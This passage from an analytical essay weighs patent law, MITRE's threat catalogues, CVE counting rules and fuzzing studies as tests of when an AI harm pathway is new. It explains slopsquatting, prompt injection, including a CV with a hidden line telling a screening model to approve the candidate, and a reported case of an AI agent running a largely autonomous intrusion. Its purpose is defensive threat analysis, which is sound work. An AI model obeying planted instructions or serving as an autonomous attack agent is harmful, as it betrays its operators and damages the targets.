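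Such evidence does not decide a case by itself. A companion case to *Graham* concerned an insecticide sprayer with a cap that prevented leaks during shipping. The manufacturer pointed to the industry's long-felt need, others' failure to meet it and the product's immediate success. Two lower courts accepted the argument, but the Supreme Court reversed them and held the patent invalid. Mandel's 2006 experiments suggest that this kind of evidence does not eliminate hindsight bias either.

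For harm pathways, the best equivalent of the failure of others is a record of earlier searches. If several competent teams examined the same system with the same goal and missed the route, that is evidence that it was non-obvious. If criminals suddenly adopt the method after it is published, that is similar evidence, since they presumably would have used it earlier if they had thought of it.

The absence of a published description is much weaker evidence. *KSR* notes that many fields contain little discussion of obvious techniques because nobody bothers to write them down. People who study harm also withhold details. An analyst who finds nothing in print therefore cannot tell whether nobody thought of the route, it was too obvious to write down, or the people who thought of it chose not to publish it.

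#### Asking before telling

A better protection is to collect judgments before the reviewers know the answer. Mandel proposed splitting the decision in two, so that decision-makers consider the problem before they learn what the inventor did. 271 Blog (2006), a patent law blog, calls this an incomplete solution but says it had produced far more accurate decisions. At the second stage, according to the blog, jurors would have to write on a form the reasons why the invention might not have been obvious.

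Threat analysts can do this more easily than courts. A team could give five specialists the reference set and a neutral statement of the attacker's goal, and ask each to list the routes they would expect before the team reveals the candidate. If four of the five had listed it, there would be little doubt that a skilled analyst would have derived it. Nobody who has seen the candidate can take part again, and five people are a small sample. But the method replaces an imaginary skilled analyst with real ones, which addresses the difficulty Mandel raises in *A Nonobvious Comparison*, that only someone with ordinary skill in a field can know what is obvious to such a person.

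### The skilled analyst with a language model

Ordinary skill depends on the field and the date. In *KSR* it meant a degree in mechanical engineering, or equivalent industry experience, together with familiarity with pedal control systems. Courts consider the education of people working in the field, the problems they face, earlier solutions to those problems, the sophistication of the technology and how quickly innovations appear. A threat analyst's skill needs a similar definition, such as three years' work on payment fraud and knowledge of the published cases. The definition also needs to specify which tools the analyst has, because an analyst with a capable language model will derive more routes than one without.

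The US patent office raised this issue in April 2024 in its *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which summarises earlier views. At a meeting the office held in 2022, panellists said that the availability of AI would raise the level of ordinary skill, which makes more inventions obvious. One added that AI might draw on earlier work from fields where people would not be expected to look. Others had cautioned that AI had not yet spread to every field. The office took no position. DWW's *US Patent and Trademark Office Requests Comments on Impact of AI* lists the office's questions, which include whether the "person" of ordinary skill must be human and how to determine which AI tools are in common use.

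In response to an earlier request in 2023, some commenters argued for a simpler rule, under which the USPTO would treat AI's contribution to an invention as obvious, either always or unless the applicant could prove otherwise. Others replied that using AI should not make an invention any more likely to be obvious. The 1952 statute supports the second group because it says that how an invention was made must not count against its patentability. The same principle makes sense for threats. A pathway is not necessarily obvious because a model suggested it once, or hard to find because a human team spent months on it.

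#### Using a model as the baseline

A more promising test is whether an ordinary model, given only the known list, would produce the candidate. Mandel's *The Non-Obvious Problem* provides a possible foundation, although it does not discuss AI. Mandel complains that the Supreme Court has never said how large an advance must be to count as non-obvious, and he proposes asking how likely a person of ordinary skill working on the same problem would have been to produce the invention.

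An analyst could estimate this probability by giving a model the reference set and the attacker's goal, asking for likely pathways many times, and counting how often the candidate appears. The count matters more than whether the candidate ever appears. If each run independently produces the candidate with probability *q*, the probability that at least one of *n* runs produces it is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *q* at 1%, a hundred runs will produce the candidate about 63% of the time and five hundred will produce it more than 99% of the time. A rule that called a pathway obvious because the model produced it at least once would therefore depend mostly on how many runs the analyst did. It would also treat a pathway that a skilled analyst could have derived as one the analyst would have derived, even though the candidate might be buried among thousands of worse suggestions.

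The model's training data must also not contain the answer. A model trained on an article about slopsquatting will readily produce the idea from a description of typosquatting, but that doesn't show that an analyst could have derived it without hindsight. An analyst can reduce this risk by using a model whose training data end before the candidate pathway became public, but such a model may be weaker than the tools analysts now use.

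Long attacks are also hard to classify. Under the EPO guidelines, a solution that takes several steps is obvious if the problem leads the skilled person from one step to the next and each step is obvious in light of the previous ones. If a skilled analyst has an 80% chance of choosing the right next step each time, the chance of getting all the way through a ten-step attack is about 11% (0.8<sup>10</sup>). The whole route would probably be obvious under the EPO's approach, but new under a rule that treats a route as obvious only if the analyst is more likely than not to derive it. The EPO's approach seems safer for threat analysis, because an attacker who gets stuck can go back and try another step.

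A model's list also provides little evidence about whether anyone could carry out the attack. Mandel distinguishes inventions that were hard to think of but easy to make, such as Post-it notes, from those that are easy to think of but hard to achieve, such as an HIV vaccine. Slopsquatting resembles the first kind, while using AI to create a dangerous pathogen resembles the second. If a model lists "engineered pathogen", that shows the idea is obvious, but a specific method of overcoming the difficulties could still be non-obvious.

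#### Published output from models

Analysts must also decide whether unread machine output belongs in the reference set. The USPTO request asks whether AI-generated disclosures that no human has reviewed should count as earlier sources, and whether it is realistic to presume that a skilled person knew of them. If someone published a million generated attack descriptions, a few would probably match pathways that researchers discover later. Counting them all would leave almost no pathway that could qualify as new, even though defenders would be no better informed. A sensible rule would count a generated description only after someone had checked it and put it where analysts would find it.

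### Where the patent analogy breaks

Patent law denies patents to obvious inventions because people will make them anyway. In *Graham*, the Court described the problem as identifying inventions that would not appear without the incentive of a patent. Mandel similarly says that obvious advances need no such incentive and that their benefits do not justify the cost of a monopoly.

A route that a skilled analyst would have derived is not new, but if nobody has defended against it, it can be more urgent for defenders than an ingenious one. Skilled attackers would probably derive it too, without encouragement, so more people are likely to try it.

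The automation pattern shows that the test can discard pathways that greatly increase losses. Suppose that fifty fraudsters each make 200 director calls a year, that 1% of the calls succeed, and that each success costs the victim £20,000. Under the model that Murray and colleagues use, the yearly loss is £2 million (50 × 200 × 0.01 × £20,000). If an AI agent lets each fraudster make 20,000 calls but is less convincing, so that only 0.2% succeed, the loss rises to £40 million. A patent examiner would be right to refuse a patent because the agent automates a manual activity with a predictable result. A bank that removed the automated version from its list for the same reason would miss a twentyfold increase in losses.

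Listing a threat also gives no one a monopoly. A patent on an obvious pedal stops other firms from making it, whereas an obvious entry on a list of threats only takes up people's time. Whether that time is well spent depends on the budget calculation in the first section, which does not include how clever the idea is.

The patent reasoning does apply when somebody is paying for discoveries. A funder who offers a prize for each overlooked pathway has good reason to refuse entries that any competent analyst would have listed. Otherwise, the fund will soon be spent on variants of slopsquatting that took little effort to devise. The funder should still pass the rejected entries to whoever maintains the defences, because obviousness bears only on whether the submitter deserves a prize, and the people the pathway threatens may have done nothing about it.

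## New if it needs its own entry in a threat taxonomy

When someone reports an unfamiliar attack method, the people who maintain a threat catalogue have to decide where to record it. They give it a separate entry if that would help the catalogue's users. By the same reasoning, a harm pathway is new if it would need its own entry in a well-kept threat taxonomy.

The most fully documented rule of this kind comes from MITRE, the American non-profit that publishes ATT&CK. MITRE's editors consider both how a method works and how defenders would detect and stop it. They can also record it as a subtype of a known method, so they don't have to call it either new or old. This makes the rule more useful to defenders than either patent test, but it suits single steps much better than whole pathways.

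### A level of detail chosen for defenders

MITRE started ATT&CK in 2013 for a research project in which one team imitated known attackers on part of MITRE's network and another tried to detect them. The teams needed a shared list of attackers' behaviour. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), which MITRE revised in 2020, explains how the editors decide what goes on the list.

The catalogue describes behaviour at four levels. A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, such as obtaining passwords. A technique is a way of achieving it, such as extracting stored credentials from the operating system. A sub-technique is a more specific way, such as reading them from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. A procedure is what a particular attacker did. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of an attacker who uses PowerShell, a Windows scripting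 tool, to inject code into LSASS and collect the credentials. That one procedure involves three entries, for PowerShell, process injection and credential dumping.

Strom and colleagues describe techniques as a middle level of abstraction. Broader models, such as Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, divide an attack into phases but don't show which actions attackers take or which countermeasures apply. Databases of malware and exploits are narrower, describing individual pieces of software with little information about when an attacker would use them. An entry at the middle level is specific enough to suggest a defence and general enough to cover many attackers.

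An analyst could choose the level of detail for harm pathways in the same way. "AI-assisted fraud" is too broad to suggest any particular countermeasure. A description that names the voice-cloning product is too narrow, because a firm's defence would be the same if the fraudster switched products.

### Six factors and three options

MITRE's editors compare behaviours on six factors to decide whether they belong in the same entry. The table applies the factors to slopsquatting, treating typosquatting as the existing entry. The third column is an illustration, not MITRE's own classification.

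| Factor | What the editors compare | Slopsquatting beside typosquatting |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the behaviour achieves | Same: the attacker's code runs on a developer's system |
| Actions | How the attacker performs it, and what triggers it | Different: a model's recommendation replaces a typing error |
| Use | Who uses it, and whether they use it differently | Similar: anyone who can upload to a public registry could use either |
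| Requirements | The components it needs or affects | Mostly the same, but slopsquatting also needs names that a model has invented |
| Detection | What defenders have to monitor | Partly different: a search for near-misspellings misses most invented names |
| Mitigations | Which countermeasures work | Largely the same: developers can install only approved packages |

The editors can then add a new technique, add a sub-technique under an existing one, or widen an existing entry to include the behaviour. A behaviour usually goes into an existing entry if the way attackers perform it and the way defenders counter it are both conceptually the same as for that entry. Slopsquatting has a different trigger from typosquatting but the same objective and much the same countermeasures, so the two would naturally be sub-techniques under a shared technique of registering deceptive package names.

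The factors have no fixed weights, and Strom and colleagues call the process "as much of an art as it is a science". Sometimes one factor is decisive. ATT&CK has separate entries for deleting files to hide evidence and deleting them to cripple the victim because the attacker's objectives differ, even though the action is the same. The editors also ask whether defenders, or the red teams that imitate attackers, would naturally group two behaviours together, and experienced people could reasonably disagree about that.

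### Process injection and SQL injection

Strom and colleagues discuss two examples with similar names and opposite results. In process injection, an attacker loads malicious code into a legitimate running program, which hides the code and may give it that program's permissions. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands through a badly secured web page, and the database runs them.

The editors gave process injection its own technique entry because they decided its core behaviour was distinct enough, and they listed the variations as sub-techniques. In most versions, a process the attacker controls requests access to a harmless process, loads code into it and forces it to run that code. Related methods leave a file on the disk or change the system's configuration, which gives defenders other chances to catch them. To detect process injection, defenders need live data on how running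 processes interact. It is hard to prevent because legitimate software uses the same functions.

The editors added SQL injection as a technical detail to an existing technique, Exploit Public-Facing Application, and left the specifics to other catalogues. Attackers can deliver the malicious commands in many ways, but defenders detect and prevent them all similarly, by checking web and database logs and writing safer code. An attacker might also use SQL injection to move around inside a network, which is a different objective, but few cases had been reported.

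In these cases, how common or serious a threat was did not decide whether it got its own entry. SQL injection is common and can lead to stolen data or control of a server, but it got no entry. An AI harm could also be common and severe without needing its own entry, as long as defenders can find the right countermeasures under an existing one.

### Why MITRE added sub-techniques

By 2020, ATT&CK's techniques varied widely in scope. In *Remapping Red Canary with ATT&CK sub-techniques*, Donohue, Nickels and Graeber contrast DLL Search Order Hijacking, one narrow way of making Windows load an attacker's code, with Process Injection, which included many different behaviours. This variation made it hard to say what a security product that "covered" a technique could detect. Strom and colleagues add that the catalogue had become so large that the purpose of some entries was unclear.

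Sub-techniques made the techniques more uniform and let editors add new details without repeatedly rewriting the techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2020) reports that 266 techniques became 156, with 260 sub-techniques under them. Techniques fell by 41%, while total entries rose by 56%, from 266 to 416. These changes came largely from reorganising the catalogue, so they don't measure how inventive attackers had been. The official July release had 272 sub-techniques, according to MITRE (2020).

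In April 2026, MITRE extended the use of sub-techniques to attacks on industrial control systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) shows nine existing entries that became sub-techniques. Default Credentials and Hardcoded Credentials, for example, moved under a new technique called Insecure Credentials. A method can therefore stop being a separate technique years after it was added, even though the method hasn't changed.

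A list of harm pathways could use the same two levels and record slopsquatting as both new and a variation of package confusion. But ATT&CK allows each sub-technique only one parent, because multiple parents would be difficult to maintain. With the same rule, editors of a harm list would have to decide, for instance, whether cloned-voice fraud belongs under impersonation or synthetic media.

### How other catalogues draw their entries

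MITRE also runs the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of flaws in software and hardware. An entry's level depends on how many of five dimensions its description specifies: behaviour, property, resource, technology and programming language. Below the most abstract entries, called pillars, a "class" typically specifies one or two of the first three dimensions. A "base" weakness specifies two or three of the five, and a "variant" specifies three to five. SQL injection is a base weakness, and a version specific to Hibernate, a database library for Java, is a variant.

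An analyst could easily adapt this approach to harm pathways by counting how many of the six parts listed in the first section a description specifies: actor, means, steps, bottleneck, target and harm. "A criminal commits fraud with a cloned voice" specifies the actor, the means and the harm, while the full description of the director fraud specifies all six. The count can stop an analyst from treating a detailed scenario as new just because it is more specific than a broad category, though it can't show that two descriptions are of the same pathway.

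CAPEC, MITRE's catalogue of attack patterns, has three levels. A meta pattern, such as command injection, describes a general method without tying it to a technology. A standard pattern, such as SQL injection, describes a more specific method. A detailed pattern gives the full course of an attack, usually against a particular technology. An example is blind SQL injection, in which the attacker infers data from how the application responds.

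Whether a pathway needs its own entry depends on who will use the taxonomy. SQL injection has its own entry in CWE and CAPEC but not in ATT&CK, though MITRE runs all three. Programmers need to distinguish SQL injection from other flaws because it requires a particular fix. People watching a network for intruders need that distinction less.

In the AI Incident Database, a "variant", described in the first section, is attached to an existing record like a sub-technique, but it must involve the same AI system. That requirement makes sense for an archive that tracks which products have harmed people. MITRE's editors would usually ignore a change of product unless it altered how the attack worked or how defenders could respond.

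MIT's AI Risk Repository was built by sorting risks from the literature into an existing taxonomy and revising the categories where risks fit poorly. The first version, in 2024, had 23 subdomains. A 2025 update added one for multi-agent risks, such as AI agents that collude or failures that spread from one agent to another. This method suits a literature survey, but it makes new categories depend on what researchers choose to write about. A harm can be missing because nobody has thought of it, or fill a category because it is fashionable.

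### Changes for AI agents in 2025 and 2026

MITRE has a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense reports that a project with industry has added new techniques, countermeasures and case studies.

MITRE's *Updates* (2025) shows that the ATLAS editors used all three options for new behaviour that year. They added techniques such as Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, in which an attacker gets an agent to send data out through its tools. They added a sub-technique to prompt injection for instructions triggered by a later event. They also widened an existing entry, LLM Plugin Compromise, and renamed it AI Agent Tool Invocation, presumably because an agent's tools play much the same role as a chatbot's plugins did.

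Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, worked with MITRE on the first 14 agent-focused techniques and sub-techniques. Its stated reason, in a post about the next round of changes in early 2026, was that traditional threat models assume a person starts each workflow, so they do not fully account for agents that call tools, fetch data and run continuously across several systems. Zenity has a commercial interest in presenting agents as a distinct problem, but its argument fits MITRE's factors, since an agent's tools are an additional component for an attacker to exploit and a defender to monitor.

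ATLAS grew quickly during this period. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 66 techniques in October 2025 and 84 in November.

ATT&CK's editors faced a different problem, because attackers were using AI to do things they already did without it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* includes an entry from the April 2026 release that covers audio, images and video that attackers create to deceive people, including synthetic voices and recordings edited by hand. The cloned voice in the director fraud would fit that entry, and the deception would fit under Impersonation, so the fraud would need no new entry.

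The catalogue has a separate entry, Query Public AI Services, for attackers who use a chatbot to research their victims, although it already had one for searching websites. The new entry says that AI lets attackers analyse public information at scale. Scale can't be the whole reason for the separate entry, because the entry on fake audio and video makes a similar point. Another reason may be that the AI company can see and block the queries, whereas a victim's defences against a fake voice are much the same however the attacker made it.

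The October 2026 release went further, adding "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques and a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, lists prompt injection among the additions. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue had included prompt injection since at least 2025, so the technique was new only to ATT&CK. An analyst who uses one catalogue as a reference set should check related catalogues too.

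### Known steps in a new combination

Most entries in ATT&CK and ATLAS describe single steps, so a new pathway built from known steps may get no new entry. Changing the order of the steps may not lead to a new entry either, because ATT&CK's tactics are unordered, according to MITRE.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, provide the best evidence for this objection. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and recorded 13,873 actions. Every action fitted an existing ATT&CK entry. But ATT&CK had no entry at the time for the behaviour that most concerned them, which was an AI agent running a whole attack and deciding what to do next without a human.

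One group in the study used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. Anthropic gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, even though several low-risk accounts used more than its 30 techniques. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with risk (*r* = 0.27). The group stood out because its agent linked reconnaissance, break-in, movement through the network and data theft into one largely autonomous operation.

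The perfect fit with ATT&CK is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose accounts with enough detail to map to the catalogue. Anthropic's own risk score partly measures how much the model contributed, so it will tend to rank AI-driven attacks highly. Neither problem affects the main point that a list of the group's techniques leaves out what was unusual about the attack.

It is reasonable that the catalogues don't list every route, because nobody could. ATT&CK's October 2026 version has 227 techniques for attacking organisations' networks, which can form about 577 billion sequences of five different techniques. Most would make no sense as attacks, but if even one in a million did, a full list would have more than half a million entries.

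The editors can also combine several steps into one entry. Process injection, for example, has three steps but counts as one technique. When some of the steps match existing techniques, Strom and colleagues advise focusing on what distinguishes the behaviour as a whole. An attack run by an AI agent could also qualify as a single entry. The agent chooses the next step, which changes the actions, and it needs software that connects it to hacking tools, which changes the requirements. Detection may differ too, since Guru and colleagues were developing signals for multistep autonomous execution that did not map neatly to ATT&CK. They were also discussing changes to the catalogue with MITRE.

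A taxonomy can have entries for sequences of steps as well as for individual steps. ATT&CK documents individual campaigns, but these are closer to incidents than to pathways because each describes a particular operation. CAPEC's detailed patterns, which often chain several standard patterns together, are a better model for a list of harm pathways because they describe a type of attack from beginning to end.

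A defender may not need a new entry for every new route. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to ATLAS techniques, drew how the steps connected, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one of those can stop several routes at once, including some that nobody has listed. This approach works well for someone choosing defences, but a catalogue of steps is the wrong reference set for a researcher who wants to know whether anyone has described the route before.

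### Pathways that nobody has used yet

ATT&CK's editors draw mainly on published reports of real attacks. Strom and colleagues say this keeps out theoretical techniques that attackers are unlikely to use because they are difficult or not very useful. But applied strictly, this policy would exclude most of what a search for overlooked AI harms is meant to find.

Besides publicly reported behaviour, the editors accept behaviour that is probably happening but underreported, and behaviour known from private reports if the technique itself is public. They can also accept techniques from published research that attackers aren't known to have used, depending on how useful the technique is and how likely attackers are to adopt it. MITRE explains that attackers often start using new methods soon after researchers publish them.

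ATLAS handles harm pathways better because it separates whether an entry exists from how strong the evidence for it is. Its editors grade each technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic test, and "realised" if an attacker has used it. Users can sort entries by grade with what the Center for Threat-Informed Defense calls a Technique Maturity filter. Slopsquatting would count as feasible based on the finding that models repeatedly invent the same package names, and Lanyado's experiment with a harmless package would arguably make it demonstrated.

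Analysts can also apply MITRE's factors without a record of attacks, leaving only the "use" factor blank. They can often work out the requirements and countermeasures in advance, and they can study detection by imitating the attack, as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) began to do with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. Strom and colleagues accept that in some fields, such as building control systems, a catalogue might have to consist largely of theoretical behaviour or methods devised by red teams. They would not call the result an ATT&CK model, but they consider it a valid use of the method.

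An editor who admits unused methods only if attackers are likely to adopt them would leave out a pathway that perhaps one group in a generation would attempt, even if it could kill millions of people. Editors of a list of AI harms therefore need to consider severity as well as likelihood when deciding what to admit. They could still use MITRE's factors to decide whether two admitted pathways belong in the same entry.

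## New if existing defences do not stop it

MITRE's editors weigh countermeasures as one of six factors. Under a simpler rule based on countermeasures alone, a pathway would be new if the measures that stop the known pathways would not stop it, and a restatement otherwise. Measures would count even if nobody had adopted them. Otherwise, every old fraud that a firm had failed to guard against would be new.

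People list threats to decide what to defend. If calling the director back defeats both a human mimic and a cloned voice, listing the cloned voice separately gives the firm nothing more to do. A variant that the call fails to stop does give the firm work to do, however small the variant looks. This rule excludes the trivial details that pass the anticipation test and keeps the obvious but undefended variants that the non-obviousness test rejects. It is probably the best rule for anyone with a defence budget. However, it gives a clear answer only once somebody has specified which defence to test, and it works badly for routes that no defence stops.

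### How the CVE programme counts flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has for years counted software vulnerabilities by remedy. It gives identifiers to publicly disclosed vulnerabilities so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Software makers, researchers and other approved bodies assign the identifiers under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August 2026.

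Under these rules, vulnerabilities should have different identifiers if they are "Independently Fixable". An older version of the guidance, MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules*, explains that two bugs meet this condition if a developer could fix one and leave the other in place. It doesn't matter whether the developer actually fixes them separately.

The current rules include an example of merging two conditions into one vulnerability. In an integer overflow, a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of a block of memory. An integer overflow can cause a buffer overflow by making the program reserve too little memory. If the buffer overflow occurs only when the integer overflow does, the two are one vulnerability and get one identifier.

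Suppose a program copies two fields, X and Y, into memory without checking the length of either. Adding a length check on X leaves Y open to attack, so the two flaws get separate CVE identifiers. MITRE's earlier guidance, *CVE Abstraction Content Decisions* (2005), sorted flaws by type and version, so the two would have shared an identifier as buffer overflows affecting the same version of the program. It also gave an example of five flaws in one program to which an analyst could reasonably assign anywhere from one to five identifiers.

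The change followed a proposal prepared for the US Department of Homeland Security, HSSEDI's *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016). Security specialists had never agreed whether a flaw's type meant its cause, its impact or the method of attack, and working out the type took extensive research. HSSEDI expected the new question to cut processing time by about 10%, but to leave the entries with less technical detail.

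People can still disagree about what "independently fixable" means. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules*, a security company's commentary on an earlier revision, describes ambiguity about flaws in protocols, frameworks and the components that products borrow from each other. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which assigns identifiers itself, asks whether a change in the affected product can address the issue, which differs from asking whether a developer can fix one flaw without fixing another. The CVE Program lists interpreting the phrase among the matters that call for judgment. If an authority can't tell whether two issues are independently fixable, it should assign one identifier. For severe AI harms, defaulting to separate pathways seems safer, because wrongly merging two pathways can leave one untested.

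#### Flaws and routes

The CVE rule needs one adjustment before it can apply to harm pathways. MITRE noted in 2005 that more than 20 file-transfer servers had suffered buffer overflows in the username field. An attacker could try much the same attack on all of them. But under the current rules, products that do not share the vulnerable code should have separate identifiers, because fixing one developer's code does not fix another's. Applying this rule literally would give the director fraud a separate entry for every firm that has to train its own clerks.

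A list of harm pathways differs from CVE because it numbers types of route rather than particular flaws. Many routes can also lead to one flaw. CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of vulnerability reports, warns developers that a report often describes one way to exploit a piece of code when attackers could reach the same code in other ways. An analyst comparing two harm pathways should therefore ask whether the same kind of measure would work against both, not whether a single repair would close both.

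### Crashes grouped by their fixes

Software testing researchers have measured how far counting bugs by the fix they need can differ from counting them by how they appear. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. Many crashes have the same cause, so researchers need a way to group them before they can count the bugs.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) compared two automatic methods of grouping crashes with grouping them by fix. The first uses coverage profiles, which record the path an input takes through the code. AFL, a popular fuzzer, counts a crash as unique if its path includes a step that no earlier crash took, or omits one that all earlier crashes took. The second, stack hashing, compares the functions active at the moment of the crash, and the study used the three most recent.

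The researchers ran AFL and a newer variant, AFLFast, on an old version of cxxfilt, a small programming utility. They then built 812 versions of cxxfilt from its later development history and tried every crashing input on each one. When a change to the code stopped an input from causing a crash, they attributed that input to the bug the change had fixed. They inspected these changes by hand to check that each fixed a single bug.

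| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Crashing inputs collected | 57,142 |
| Distinct crashes by coverage profile | 57,044 |
| Distinct crashes by stack hash | 595 |
| Distinct bugs, by the fix that removed them | 9 |

The lower three rows leave out the 98 inputs that still crashed the latest version. Coverage profiles overcounted bugs by a factor of more than 6,000, and stack hashes by a factor of 66. One bug accounted for 31,103 inputs and 362 different hashes.

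Stack hashing also grouped different bugs together. About 16% of the hashes matched more than one bug, and one bug shared all its hashes with other bugs. A tester who kept one crash per hash could have discarded the only evidence of a separate bug. Merging entries in a list of harm pathways because they look alike carries the same risk.

Overcounting can also change which search method seems better. AFLFast found far more "unique" crashes than AFL (*p* = 10<sup>−10</sup>), but the difference in actual bugs was small and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.066). A funder who compared two teams by how many AI harms each listed could easily reward the wrong team.

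The experiment covered only one program, and Klees and colleagues left open whether the pattern holds for others. More importantly, the experiment can't show that grouping by fix is correct, because they defined a distinct bug by its fix. They concede that what counts as a distinct bug is "a subjective question with no easy answer". Counting fixes also took judgment, because one change had imported a batch of corrections, which they divided by hand into five. If they had counted that change as one fix, they would have counted five bugs instead of nine.

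Later work has generally accepted the result. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023) still describes AFL's default count as too high and uses stack traces instead, but warns that these fail when the crash corrupts the stack. *FuzzerAid* (2022) uses developers' patches to determine which crashes belong together, provided the patches are "minimal", meaning that they fix nothing else.

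Official identifiers have not been a reliable substitute for this work. *SoK* (2024), which reviewed 150 fuzzing papers, found that researchers had requested and received CVE identifiers of questionable quality. Any register that credits new entries will probably attract the same behaviour, however it counts them.

### Prompt injection and SQL injection

Prompt injection and SQL injection look alike but need different defences. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), discusses them in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He writes that many experienced security professionals assume the two attacks are conceptually similar, and that this assumption can severely undermine their defences.

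Prompt injection resembles SQL injection in that an attacker supplies data and the system treats it as an instruction, though the system is a language model rather than a database. In David C's example of prompt injection, a recruiter's system asks a language model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview.

Developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the text a visitor types into a web page, so the database can't interpret that text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the CV as data, or train the model to give priority to their own instructions, but these methods only make an attack less likely to succeed. Blocking known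 phrases is weaker still, because an attacker can keep rewording the attack. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be.

He suggests treating it instead as a "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker tricks a program into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Developers can correct an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable", so the best defence is to limit what a successful attacker could achieve. For example, a model reading email from a stranger should not have access to tools the stranger would not be allowed to use.

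If his account is right, prompt injection is clearly a new pathway under the remedy rule, because parameterised queries do not stop it. This holds even for an analyst whose reference set fully describes SQL injection. ATT&CK's editors also compared countermeasures, but they treated SQL injection itself as only a detail of a broader technique.

#### The case for keeping the comparison

A shared description can still be useful when the remedies differ. David C himself writes that confusing data with instructions is a recurring security problem that also underlies cross-site scripting (where an attacker plants code in a web page) and buffer overflow exploits. A developer who knows the pattern has reason to suspect any new system that reads strangers' text alongside its own instructions, even before anyone has attacked it.

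The comparison also conveys urgency well. ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC* reports an earlier warning in which the centre itself drew the parallel. David C uses the history of SQL injection for the same purpose. Attackers were using it in the 1990s, but it peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had defended them. Better defaults made it rare only after a decade of breaches, and he fears a similar wave as companies build language models into most of their applications.

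These two positions are compatible, because people use the shared description to find problems and the remedy to address them. It is a mistake, though, to infer a shared remedy from a shared description. A list could avoid this mistake by placing both attacks under a heading such as "data treated as instructions" and giving each its own entry and countermeasures.

The verdict depends partly on a forecast, because much of the reason for separating the attacks would disappear if researchers built a model that reliably kept instructions apart from data. It also depends on which defence the analyst considers. Limiting a system's permissions reduces the damage from both attacks, so an analyst who thought of permissions first might merge them.

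### Naming the measure

If a defence is broad enough, it can make unrelated pathways look like one. A firm that disconnected its computers and stopped making payments would be safe from SQL injection, slopsquatting and the director fraud, but nobody would call these one pathway. Fuzzing researchers avoid this problem by requiring the fix to be minimal. The CVE rules have a similar safeguard for flaws that arise when one product uses another's functionality or specification. If there is a secure way to use it, each vulnerable implementation gets its own identifier, even though abandoning the specification would protect them all. The implementations share an identifier only if there is no secure way.

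Another difficulty is that one route may have several independent fixes. Consider three ways to harm the invented firm from the first section:

- A caller posing as the director asks a clerk for the staff's payroll records.
- A caller posing as the director asks the clerk for a payment.
- A dishonest clerk pays himself, and nobody calls.

Calling the director back stops both the payroll call and the payment call. Requiring a second person to approve payments stops both the payment call and the clerk's theft. If two pathways count as the same whenever one measure stops both, the payment call is the same as the payroll call and the same as the theft. But the payroll call and the theft are different, because neither measure stops both. This rule cannot sort pathways into entries, because it would put the payment call in the same entry as two pathways that need separate entries.

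Grouping pathways by the cheapest sufficient measure against each one removes the contradiction. Let *m*(*P*) be the cheapest measure that reduces the risk from pathway *P* to a level the defender can accept. Two pathways *P* and *Q* share an entry if *m*(*P*) = *m*(*Q*). Apart from ties, each pathway has exactly one such measure, so it belongs to exactly one entry. If calling back is cheaper than adding a second approver, the two calls share an entry and the theft has its own. Shutting down the firm's payments costs too much to be the cheapest sufficient measure for any of these pathways.

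#### Measures that are cheaper together

This version also has a flaw, because a measure that isn't worth its cost against one pathway can be worth it against two. The costs below are invented.

| Measure | Cost | Stops typosquatting | Stops slopsquatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn developers about near-misspellings | 3 | Yes | No |
| Warn developers about names that models often invent | 3 | No | Yes |
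| Allow only approved packages | 4 | Yes | Yes |

If the defender picks the cheapest measure for each attack separately, the two measures differ, so the attacks get two entries and the defender spends 6. But the approved list stops both attacks for 4, so a defender who considers them together needs only one entry.

An analyst could instead find the cheapest combination of measures that covers the whole list, and group pathways by the measure that handles them. This matches how a sensible defender spends money. But each grouping then depends on the rest of the list, so adding one pathway can regroup entries that were undisputed. Costs also differ between defenders. A bank that already keeps an approved list pays nothing extra to use it, while a small software firm might find the two warnings cheaper.

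Naming the specific defence lets other people check the claim. For example, "Slopsquatting is covered because we install only approved packages" is much easier to test than "Slopsquatting is covered by our entry on typosquatting". A firm without an approved list can see at once that the first claim does not apply to it.

#### Pathways with no sufficient measure

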